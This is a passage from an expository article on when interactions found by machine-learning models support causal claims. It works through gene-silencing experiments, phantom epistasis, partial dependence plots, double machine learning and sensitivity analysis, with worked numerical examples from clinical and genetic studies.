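The healthy cells provide the best evidence of an interaction. Silencing CCDC141 had no clear effect by itself, but it added 2.7 percentage points to the effect of silencing IGF1R. In the cells with the mutation, the two separate effects add up to 8.5% (5.3 + 3.2), the same reduction as from silencing both genes.

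Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a non-additive effect in both kinds of cell (p < 0.0001). Their test fits the equation

median diameter = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ record whether each gene was silenced and μ is the baseline for the batch of cells. The coefficient β₁₂ is the familiar difference of differences. The test used only batches in which silencing had removed more than 60% of the target gene's messages, which may explain why its result differs from the sum of the averages in the table. The choice of scale matters too. If the same cells are compared by volume, which varies with the cube of the diameter, the separate reductions are 15.1% and 9.3%, and the joint reduction of 23.4% is smaller than their sum.

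The tiny p-values also need caution, because the roughly 13,000 to 52,000 cells measured for each silenced gene or pair came from only two to four batches. Cells in a batch share growing conditions and how well the silencing worked, so their measurements are not independent. Suppose that silencing removed 60% of CCDC141's messenger RNA when CCDC141 was targeted alone and 80% when IGF1R was targeted too. If the effect on cell size is proportional, CCDC141 might account for a 3% reduction in the first case and 4% in the second. The joint effect would then exceed the sum of the separate effects by one percentage point without any interaction, and with so many cells the difference would probably be statistically significant. However, the researchers simulated unequal silencing and found that it did not usually produce many false positives under realistic conditions.

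The result for CCDC141 and TTN is harder to interpret. In the cells with the mutation, silencing both genes reduced the diameter by 3.3%, hardly more than silencing CCDC141 alone did. The estimated interaction also had opposite signs in the two cell types. Interactions of either sign count as non-additive, but they would need different biological explanations.

The preprint describes no tests of gene pairs that the forest had not selected, so it is hard to judge how well the forest selects them. If half of all pairs of heart genes had detectable non-additive effects on cell size, two pairs chosen at random would both show such effects a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these genes than about the method that selected them. Silencing some pairs that the forest ranked low would show how often those pairs also have non-additive effects.

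### From cells to patients

Because the researchers chose which genes to silence, no undiagnosed illness or treatment rule can explain the changes in cell size. If the non-additivity in healthy cells is replicated in more batches, it is a causal interaction in VanderWeele's sense, on the scale of cell diameter. It does not show that the two proteins act on each other, because they might affect separate steps in the cell's growth, like the two exposures that each raised the chance of a different step in a disease.

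The experiment also does not directly test the interaction the forest found in people. It silenced genes, while the forest used variants that may change a gene's activity only slightly, or may affect a different gene. Silencing removes most of a gene's messenger RNA for two days, whereas people carry a variant from conception. A direct test would edit the variants into cells, one at a time and then together. The cells in the dish also had no blood pressure to work against, and a heart's mass depends on its connective tissue and the number of muscle cells as well as the size of those cells.

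It is also unclear whether smaller cells would help a patient. Variants that shorten titin are a common cause of a different heart disease, in which the heart becomes enlarged and weak, so a drug that suppressed TTN could be dangerous. According to Kay, Ashley expects future treatments to target more than one gene and would start the search with pairs like these. In the cells with the mutation, silencing IGF1R alone achieved about 60% of the reduction from silencing it together with CCDC141, so the benefit of the remaining 40% or so would have to outweigh the extra risks of a drug that targeted both.

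### Interactions that replicated and were still wrong

CCDC141 and TTN are neighbours on the same chromosome, and interactions between neighbouring variants have misled geneticists before. Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew their prominent 2014 *Nature* report. They had measured the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people and found 501 pairs of variants that appeared to interact. Thirty of these interactions appeared again in two other datasets.

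Later in 2014, Wood and colleagues repeated the analysis in people whose whole genomes they had sequenced. Many of the interactions replicated again. But sequencing revealed many variants beyond the roughly 530,000 that the original study had measured. When Wood and colleagues added to the analysis the variant most strongly associated with each gene's activity, none of the interactions remained significant, according to Ignatieva and Ferreira.

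One unmeasured variant can do this. Suppose this variant, C, adds one unit to a gene's activity, and variants A and B have no effect on it.

| Measured variants | Share who also carry C | Average added activity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 5% | 0.05 |
| A only | 10% | 0.10 |
| B only | 10% | 0.10 |
| Both | 60% | 0.60 |

The interaction between A and B is 0.45 units (0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05), although C's effect is purely additive. This pattern can arise if C first appeared in an ancestor whose chromosome already carried A and B, because descendants then tended to inherit all three together. Geneticists call such an interaction phantom epistasis.

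Ignatieva and Ferreira show that a weighted sum of A, B and the hidden variant can reproduce the product of A and B whether the hidden variant occurs mainly in people with both A and B, A only, B only, or neither.

Replicating the finding in a second sample from the same population would not expose the false interaction. People in that sample inherited the same stretches of DNA from the same ancestors, so C accompanies A and B there too. A larger sample would make the false interaction look more statistically certain.

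In their reply to Wood's group, Hemani and colleagues argued that this could not explain interactions between variants far apart in the genome, which people do not inherit together. But they later found that the standard test for interactions can produce too many false positives even for distant pairs if a variant with a large effect lies near the gene and the data capture it imperfectly. In the retraction, they say they no longer know whether their interactions came from biology or from inflated test results.

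All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021) quotes the senior author as saying that the original interpretation was "no longer fully valid". They disagreed about whether a changed interpretation was a reason to retract the paper when the interactions were still in the data.

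Ignatieva and Ferreira later re-examined 12 of the interactions between nearby variants, using reconstructed family trees of DNA from 503 Europeans. For each pair, they calculated how large an effect a hidden variant would need to produce the interaction. They found candidate variants that would need an effect of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations. They conclude that these data cannot distinguish an interaction from the effect of a single additive variant, but not that all 12 interactions are false.

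Some reported interactions are harder to explain this way. *Whole genome sequencing reveals epistasis effects within RET for Hirschsprung disease* reports interactions between variants near RET, a gene linked to Hirschsprung disease, in which babies are born without some of the nerve cells in the bowel. Sequencing measures nearly all variants, so a hidden one is less likely, but it can still miss repetitive stretches and large rearrangements of DNA.

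*Are Genetic Interactions Influencing Gene Expression Evidence for Biological Epistasis* found 1,119 interactions in laboratory-grown immune cells and replicated 363 of the 803 it could test in other data. The study did not treat replication as proof, and also checked for several artefacts besides hidden variants. One is a floor effect. If either of two variants nearly switches a gene off, the other cannot lower its activity much further, so the two appear to interact. Another is a shortage of people with certain combinations of variants. If two unlinked variants each have a frequency of 10%, only one person in 10,000 has two copies of both, so a study of 846 people would probably include nobody with that combination.

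Wang and colleagues report that the squared correlation between any two of their 283 selected variants was below 0.6, and take this as evidence that CCDC141 and TTN have independent roles. But a squared correlation of 0.6 is a correlation of 0.77, so variants below this threshold can still be far from independent. Ignatieva and Ferreira also warn that neither a low correlation nor a long distance between two variants is enough to rule out phantom epistasis. It is less likely for CCDC141 and IGF1R, which are on different chromosomes, though the history of the 2014 report shows that it is still possible. The cell experiment cannot rule it out either, because silencing CCDC141 and TTN could have a non-additive effect even if the interaction in the heart scans comes from a single hidden variant.

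### Why genotypes are easier to test than blood tests

Despite these problems, genotypes have advantages over blood tests. Inherited variants are fixed at conception, so kidney disease, dehydration, steroids and dialysis cannot change them. If a variant is associated with heart mass, the heart did not cause the variant. Laboratories also measure most common variants very accurately, whereas a white-cell count is a noisy measure of inflammation. Finally, no drug changes only a patient's urea, whereas researchers can silence a chosen gene, although the RNA they use may sometimes affect other genes as well.

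This leaves fewer rival explanations than there were for white cells and urea. The first is linked variants, and the second is ancestry, which can produce correlations between variants on different chromosomes. Suppose 10% of a study's participants come from a population in which 80% of people carry each of two variants, compared with 20% of everyone else. As in the example of the undiagnosed illness, 64% of participants with both variants would come from that population, compared with 10% of those with one and 0.7% of those with neither. If diet made hearts in that population 10 grams heavier, the variants would show an interaction of 4.5 grams even if neither affected the heart.

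Geneticists usually correct for ancestry by adding summaries of each person's overall genetic background to the model. Ignatieva and Ferreira expect this to remove most of the problem. Wang and colleagues adjusted their initial scans for five such summaries and studied only people of White British ancestry, but that restriction means their findings may not apply to other groups.

Finding the interacting pairs remains difficult. A test of 530,000 variants involves about 140 billion pairs, so a real interaction must be very strong to stand out from chance. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* describes a method that measures the combined interaction effects of many variants instead of searching for individual pairs. This makes weak interactions easier to detect, but a laboratory cannot determine from a combined signal which two genes to silence.

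## What must be added before an interaction supports a causal claim

Researchers could silence two genes in a dish of heart cells and measure the result. Someone who finds an interaction in hospital records usually can't set either feature, so they have to rely on assumptions and further data. This work can barely begin for white cells and urea, because nobody has said what it would mean to change either one.

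Two drugs make an easier case. Suppose a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, contains a positive interaction between ibuprofen and diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more water. Doctors choose both drugs, and both can reduce blood flow through the kidneys, so a causal interaction is plausible. Researchers could test it in this order:

| Step | For ibuprofen and diuretics | What researchers can then claim |
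|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the interventions, population, time and scale | Prescribe ibuprofen or no painkiller, and a diuretic or none, to people over 65 with high blood pressure; subtract their risks of kidney injury within 30 days | The question has a definite answer |
| 2. Draw the assumed causal diagram | Heart failure leads to diuretics and harms the kidneys; doctors avoid ibuprofen if the kidneys are weak | Readers can see the assumptions and dispute them |
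| 3. Choose adjustment variables for each drug | Heart failure, diabetes and kidney function, all measured before the prescriptions | The records can, or cannot, answer the question if the diagram is right |
| 4. Estimate the interaction with a method designed for it | Compare the four combinations of drugs after adjustment | The causal interaction has about this size if the diagram is right |
| 5. Test sensitivity to hidden causes | Calculate how unevenly frailty would have to be spread across the four groups | A hidden cause would need this strength to explain the result |
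| 6. Use negative controls | Repeat the analysis with paracetamol in place of ibuprofen | Some specific rival explanations have failed a test |
| 7. Confirm in data with different confounding | Use hospitals that prescribe the drugs for other reasons | The result does not depend on one set of prescribing habits |
| 8. Intervene | Randomise one drug or both | Effect modification (one drug) or causal interaction (both) |

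Researchers who begin with a trained model have usually skipped the first three steps, which produce no estimate. But someone who chooses the scale or the time limit after seeing the results can pick whichever makes the interaction largest. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) advise researchers to specify the question and the expected relationships before they analyse the data, so that nobody mistakes an exploratory finding for a prediction.

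### When a dependence plot equals a causal effect

Sometimes an ordinary prediction model can supply the estimate in step 4. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence: the partial dependence plot has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a method for estimating causal effects from observational data. Let A be the feature of interest, C all the other features in the model, and g the model's prediction. The height of the plot at A = a is

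E_C[g(a, C)],

the average prediction after an analyst sets A to a in every record. The adjustment formula is

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E_C[ E[Y | A = a, C] ],

where do(A = a) means that someone sets A to a in the world. An accurate model has g close to E[Y | A, C], so the two averages agree if C meets two conditions. It must contain no effect of A, and it must block every back-door path between A and the outcome. A back-door path is a chain of causal links that starts with an arrow into A. For example, heart failure leads to a diuretic prescription and also to kidney injury. Adjusting for heart failure blocks that path, whereas adjusting for a collider can open a new one.

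The formula gives the right answer in the earlier example of an undiagnosed illness, where two harmless markers had an interaction of 20.1 percentage points. If the hospital had recorded the illness, an accurate model's average prediction would be 9.5% for every combination of markers (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5), and the plot would show no effect and no interaction. Conditional averaging would again produce an interaction of 20.1 points, because it gives ill patients more weight where both markers are high. The analyst also has to average probabilities, because averaging log-odds estimates a different quantity.

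Zhao and Hastie call it a fairly strong requirement that feature A affect none of the other features, and in a clinical model with hundreds of features this will seldom hold. For a causal interpretation, they ask for an accurate model, enough subject knowledge to justify the causal diagram, and a suitable plot. Even then, they say the plot should not replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study. In one of their examples, house prices around Boston hardly changed as air pollution rose to a certain level, then dropped above it. To interpret this causally, they had to assume that pollution affected none of the other features and that those features blocked every back-door path. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

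When C does contain effects of A, the plot leaves out whatever A does through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows a "natural direct effect", the effect of changing A while every other feature keeps its original value. In Zhao and Hastie's data on cars, Japanese models went much further on a gallon of fuel than American ones, which had larger engines. Holding engine size and the other features fixed made the difference much smaller. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first includes the fuel saved by the smaller Japanese engines.

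### Two features at once

Zhao and Hastie define the plot for any set of features, so the same argument covers a pair. The difference of differences

E_C[g(1,1,C)] − E_C[g(1,0,C)] − E_C[g(0,1,C)] + E_C[g(0,0,C)]

equals the causal interaction if C contains no effect of A or of B and blocks the back-door paths from both. There must also be patients with all four combinations of A and B at every level of C. If doctors never give ibuprofen to people who have heart failure and take diuretics, the model has to extrapolate for exactly the patients who matter most.

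Neither feature should be a consequence of the other. Suppose the features were ibuprofen and blood pressure, which ibuprofen can raise. The calculation holds blood pressure fixed while it changes ibuprofen, so it misses any harm that ibuprofen does by raising blood pressure. Fluid retention creates a worse problem. It raises blood pressure and may harm the kidneys in other ways, so the analyst has to adjust for it to estimate the effect of blood pressure. But ibuprofen causes fluid retention, so the analyst must not adjust for it when estimating the effect of ibuprofen. Epidemiologists have methods for exposures that follow one another, but a dependence plot does not use them.

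A researcher who wants to show only effect modification by B does not need to block B's back-door paths. The researcher must then average over C separately among the patients with each value of B, instead of among all patients.

Predictive accuracy can't guide the choice of adjustment variables. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure, with one recorded confounder and one recorded collider. A regression with the drug and the confounder recovered the true effect. Adding the collider and another variable gave the best fit of the models they compared, but made the drug appear to raise blood pressure.

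### Double machine learning

The developers of SHAP have warned against causal readings of its plots. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, reports a simulation of 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. The team, which included Scott Lundberg, the first author of the kidney study, knew the true effect of every feature because they wrote the simulation.

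In the SHAP plots of an XGBoost model trained on eight features, customers who reported more software bugs seemed more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts seemed less likely to. The first pattern arose because customers who needed the product used it more and reported more bugs. The second arose because sales staff gave discounts to customers who seemed uninterested. Advertising also appeared to increase renewals, although it had no effect. The company spent more on advertising to frequent users and customers with a recent upgrade, so the model could use advertising as a summary of both. SHAP did recover the effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to every other feature, measured or unmeasured, but few blood tests are this independent of other features.

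Double machine learning can correct the mistake about advertising. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the exposure A from its possible confounders, X.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome Y from the same confounders.
3. Use the part of A that the first model could not predict to predict the part of Y that the second could not.

To see why this works, suppose that Y = θA + h(X) + ε, where θ is the causal effect, h is any function of the confounders and ε is noise. Averaging both sides among people with the same X, and subtracting the result, gives

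Y − E[Y | X] = θ(A − E[A | X]) + ε.

The function h drops out, so the analyst does not have to specify its shape. For advertising, the method correctly gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

It failed for discounts. Their true effect was small and positive, but double machine learning estimated a large negative one, because the records did not include how much each customer needed the product. A simpler example shows how the sign can change. Let need N and random variation v be independent, each with variance 1. The discount is D = v − N, and the tendency to renew is 0.2D + N. The estimated slope is then

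0.2 + Cov(N, D)/Var(D) = 0.2 − 1/2 = −0.3,

and more data will only make the wrong answer more precise.

The method also underestimates a feature's effect if X includes consequences of that feature. In the simulation, sales calls raised renewals partly by increasing other contact with the customer, so adjusting for that contact removes part of the calls' estimated benefit. When the diagram is uncertain, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for a feature than to leave it out. That advice does not account for colliders, and adjusting for them reversed the sign of the drug's effect in the blood-pressure simulation.

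Dillon and colleagues estimate single effects, but the algebra extends to a pair. If

Y = θ₁A + θ₂B + θ₁₂AB + h(X) + ε,

the analyst trains models to predict A, B, their product AB and Y from X, then regresses the unexplained part of Y on the other three unexplained parts. The coefficient θ₁₂ is the interaction. The product needs a model of its own, because multiplying the unexplained parts of A and B gives a different quantity. For a yes-or-no outcome, θ₁₂ is on the additive scale. X must now contain the confounders of both exposures and no consequence of either.

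### Hidden causes and how to look for them

No method can adjust for a cause that nobody recorded, but researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be. Suppose a hidden condition adds δ to everyone's risk, whatever their exposures. Let q₁₁ be the share of people with both exposures who have the condition, and so on for the other groups. The false interaction on the additive scale is

δ(q₁₁ − q₁₀ − q₀₁ + q₀₀).

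For the undiagnosed illness, δ was 45 points and the shares were 64%, 10%, 10% and 0.7%, which gives the 20.1 points from before.

Suppose the adjusted interaction between ibuprofen and diuretics is 4 percentage points, and frailty adds 20 points to the risk of kidney injury. Frailty could explain the whole interaction if it affected 35% of people who take both drugs, 10% of those who take only one and 5% of those who take neither. Doctors can judge whether such a steep rise is plausible. If the shares were 25%, 15% and 5%, frailty would exaggerate the effect of each drug but leave the interaction unchanged (25 − 15 − 15 + 5 = 0). An interaction estimate can therefore be correct even when confounding biases both of the separate effects, but only if the hidden condition adds the same amount of risk in every group.

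A negative control is a comparison in which the causal effect should be absent but the suspected bias should remain. People take paracetamol for many of the same reasons as ibuprofen, and at normal doses it has little effect on blood flow through the kidneys. If paracetamol and diuretics show a similar interaction, pain or frailty is probably responsible. Researchers can also look at kidney injuries in the month before either drug was prescribed, which the prescriptions could not have caused. An interaction in that month would point to a difference between the patients. Passing these tests rules out only hidden causes that would have affected the control in the same way.

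Further data from similar hospitals would probably repeat the same bias, as the replicated gene interactions did. Data from a hospital that changed its standard painkiller from ibuprofen to paracetamol on a fixed date would be more informative, because the date has nothing to do with how frail each patient is. Van Aalst and colleagues recommend such natural experiments when researchers can't intervene. They also warn against treating agreement between models as reassurance, because models built on the same wrong diagram will agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement between well-fitting models does show that the data do not settle the question.

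A trial could randomise both drugs, but it would be hard to justify giving older people a combination that may harm their kidneys. A safer trial would randomly assign existing ibuprofen users to stop or continue. It could show whether stopping helps more in people on diuretics, the kind of result the steroid trials gave for CRP.

### Causal software and a question without an intervention

Software can run step 4 even if nobody has done step 1. *Machine learning for biomarker-driven thalassemia diagnosis* (ElRashidy, Elsabagh and colleagues, 2026) applied several causal methods to screening records from West Bengal. Thalassaemia is an inherited disorder in which the body makes too little normal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Carriers of one common type usually have a raised level of HbA2, a minor form of haemoglobin, and laboratories use that level to diagnose them.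 The study used HbA2 as the "treatment" and the diagnosis as the outcome.

But a mutation causes both the raised HbA2 and thalassaemia. Raising HbA2 in a healthy person might lead a laboratory to record a diagnosis of thalassaemia, but it would not cause the disorder. The estimated effect therefore partly reflects how laboratories make the diagnosis.

The estimates are also hard to interpret. An adjusted regression estimated an effect of 0.30, and a method that weights people by their probability of having a high HbA2 estimated 1.06. The first is a change per unit of HbA2 and the second compares people above and below the median, so neither confirms the other. The outcome had 15 diagnostic categories, and the researchers used label encoding, which assigns each category an integer without regard to severity. An effect of 1.06 could therefore mean about one step along an arbitrary list. The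 researchers also report the dataset's size as 13,031 records in one place and 500 in another.

ElRashidy and colleagues drew a causal diagram and said that they avoided adjusting for possible consequences of HbA2. But their adjustment variables include the average size of red cells and the amount of haemoglobin in each, both of which they mark as possible colliders in their own table. They also include HbA0, the main form of haemoglobin. Because HbA0 and HbA2 are shares of the same total, one can hardly rise unless another share falls, and their correlation in these records was −0.87. The adjusted estimate therefore describes a change that could hardly happen, in which HbA2 rises while HbA0 and the other main share stay fixed.

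The paper also reports what amounts to an interaction with age. The estimated effect of HbA2 was 1.35 in adolescents, 1.09 in adults and 0.89 in children, which the paper cites as support for interpreting the marker differently by age. It gives no intervals for these groups. Its "sensitivity analysis" recalculates the overall estimate on resampled records, which measures sampling error but not the influence of a hidden cause, so the interval would be just as narrow around an estimate with no causal meaning. With DNA tests as the reference, researchers could instead test whether HbA2 identifies carriers equally well at every age, which is a useful predictive question.

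### What a model can help people understand

Philosophers disagree about what a prediction model needs before it can help someone understand a disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty" rather than complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

Sullivan's paper is mainly about deep neural networks, but it introduces the idea with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model explains how mild preferences alone could produce segregation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that such preferences influence where people move, and some limited evidence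 came only years later. On this view, the kidney model would at most explain how inflammation and urea could combine to damage the kidneys. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that stronger outside evidence should be required when a mistake would do more harm. A plot might then justify a laboratory experiment but not a change in treatment.

*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) objects that this gives prediction models too large a role in explanation. Jensen argues that these models already have an empirical basis, but that the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find is unknown, a problem the paper calls "mechanism uncertainty". This account fits the kidney model better, because Lundberg and colleagues started with data and added the mechanism when they interpreted the plot, whereas Schelling started with a mechanism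 and had no data. In practice, both views call for evidence from outside the model. Setting complexity aside is also difficult, because researchers can't look for evidence about a pattern until they know that the model has learned it, and the explanation tool may have created the pattern.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues for a more modest use of explanation tools, to support conclusions about associations in the world. This requires researchers to first state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know. They then check that a perfect predictor could supply that quantity, choose a tool that would extract it, estimate it and calculate the uncertainty. In the paper's example, a neural network that predicts students' mathematics grades is used to estimate how the expected grade varies with the Portuguese grade.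 The estimate is fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, and very uncertain outside that range, where there are few students.

The same procedure would improve many reports of interactions. For the kidney data, an estimand might be how the difference in four-year risk between patients with high and normal white-cell counts varies with urea. Researchers can answer this clear question about the cohort without referring to inflammation.

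The uncertainty estimate is the weak point, because to include the error from training the model, Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the algorithm would find the best predictor on average over many training sets. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. Boosted trees may well violate it, since SHAP values from XGBoost tended to underestimate a known interaction in the Swedish simulation.

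Freiesleben and colleagues also prefer conditional averaging because marginal averaging can produce unrealistic patients. But conditional averaging can mislead when the goal is to find interactions, because conditional SHAP values can show an interaction in a model that only adds two correlated features. The back-door formula needs marginal averaging, so the right choice depends on the estimand. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a dependence plot can identify a causal effect when the back-door conditions hold. Otherwise they limit their claims to associations, which do not establish what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's treatment.

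### Uses that need less evidence

A learned interaction can be useful even if it is not causal. An odd surface can expose a data error, such as a urea of 0 recorded for untested patients. It can also reveal an effect of care, as the asthma rule did, though researchers need treatment records to confirm that explanation. Interactions can also help a laboratory choose its next experiment, because a false lead there wastes time and money but does not harm patients.

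Learned interactions can also improve a conventional model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, studied falls and related injuries in 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. They trained a random forest, used its SHAP values to select 221 interactions, and added these to a Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event. This raised the C-index, a version of the AUC for such models, from 0.805 to 0.811 on held-out patients. Dropping uninformative features and adding curved effects brought it to 0.815, close to the forest's 0.820. Doctors can read every term in the final regression, which they could not do with the forest.

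This supports a predictive claim about the 221 interactions as a group, but the evidence for any single pair is much weaker. Yan and colleagues divided patients by one feature, such as age, and selected the pair if another feature's SHAP values differed between the groups. Such a difference can occur without an interaction. Suppose a stroke adds 1 unit to the risk score at any age, and 10% of all patients have had one. The SHAP value for stroke is then +0.9 for those patients and −0.1 for everyone else. If 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have had a stroke, the average is +0.10 in the older group and −0.08 in the younger group, even though the model only adds the effects of age and stroke.

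Yan and colleagues also report that existing literature supported all of their recommendations. This adds little support, because it is easy to find a study that makes almost any pairing of common drugs, frailty and old age seem plausible.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Van Aalst and colleagues ask researchers to report each claim at the level the evidence supports, and to separate what they assumed from what they found. Even careful researchers can find this difficult. Yan and colleagues state that SHAP values represent predictive associations and that any intervention would first need causal research or a trial. But in their results they write that the effects of several factors on falls "are modified by age", which is usually a causal claim in epidemiology. ElRashidy and colleagues go further and conclude that haemoglobin-related features "exert significant causal influence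 on thalassemia diagnosis".

| Evidence | Justified wording | Unjustified wording |
|---|---|---|
| A SHAP plot of one kidney model | "In this model, a high white-cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea was high." | "Inflammation makes high urea more damaging." |
| Better predictions of falls in held-out patients | "Adding these interactions as a group improved prediction." | "Age modifies the effect of stroke on falls." |
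| An adjusted estimate from records of two drugs | "If our diagram is right, ibuprofen adds 4 points more to the risk of kidney injury in people who take diuretics." | "Our causal model proves that the drugs interact." |
| Trials that randomised steroids but not CRP | "Steroids reduced deaths more in patients with high CRP." | "High CRP causes deaths from pneumonia." |
| An experiment that silenced two genes | "Silencing both genes shrank healthy cells by more than the sum of the separate effects." | "The two proteins act on each other." |

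Adding "may" to an unjustified claim does little to improve it. "Inflammation may interact with high urea" would be hard to deny whatever the plot showed, and it doesn't tell readers how to test the claim. Lundberg and colleagues could have written that a high white-cell count raised the predicted risk of kidney failure more in patients with high urea. They could have added that advanced disease could produce the same pattern, and that predicting the yearly change in filtration would help tell the two explanations apart.
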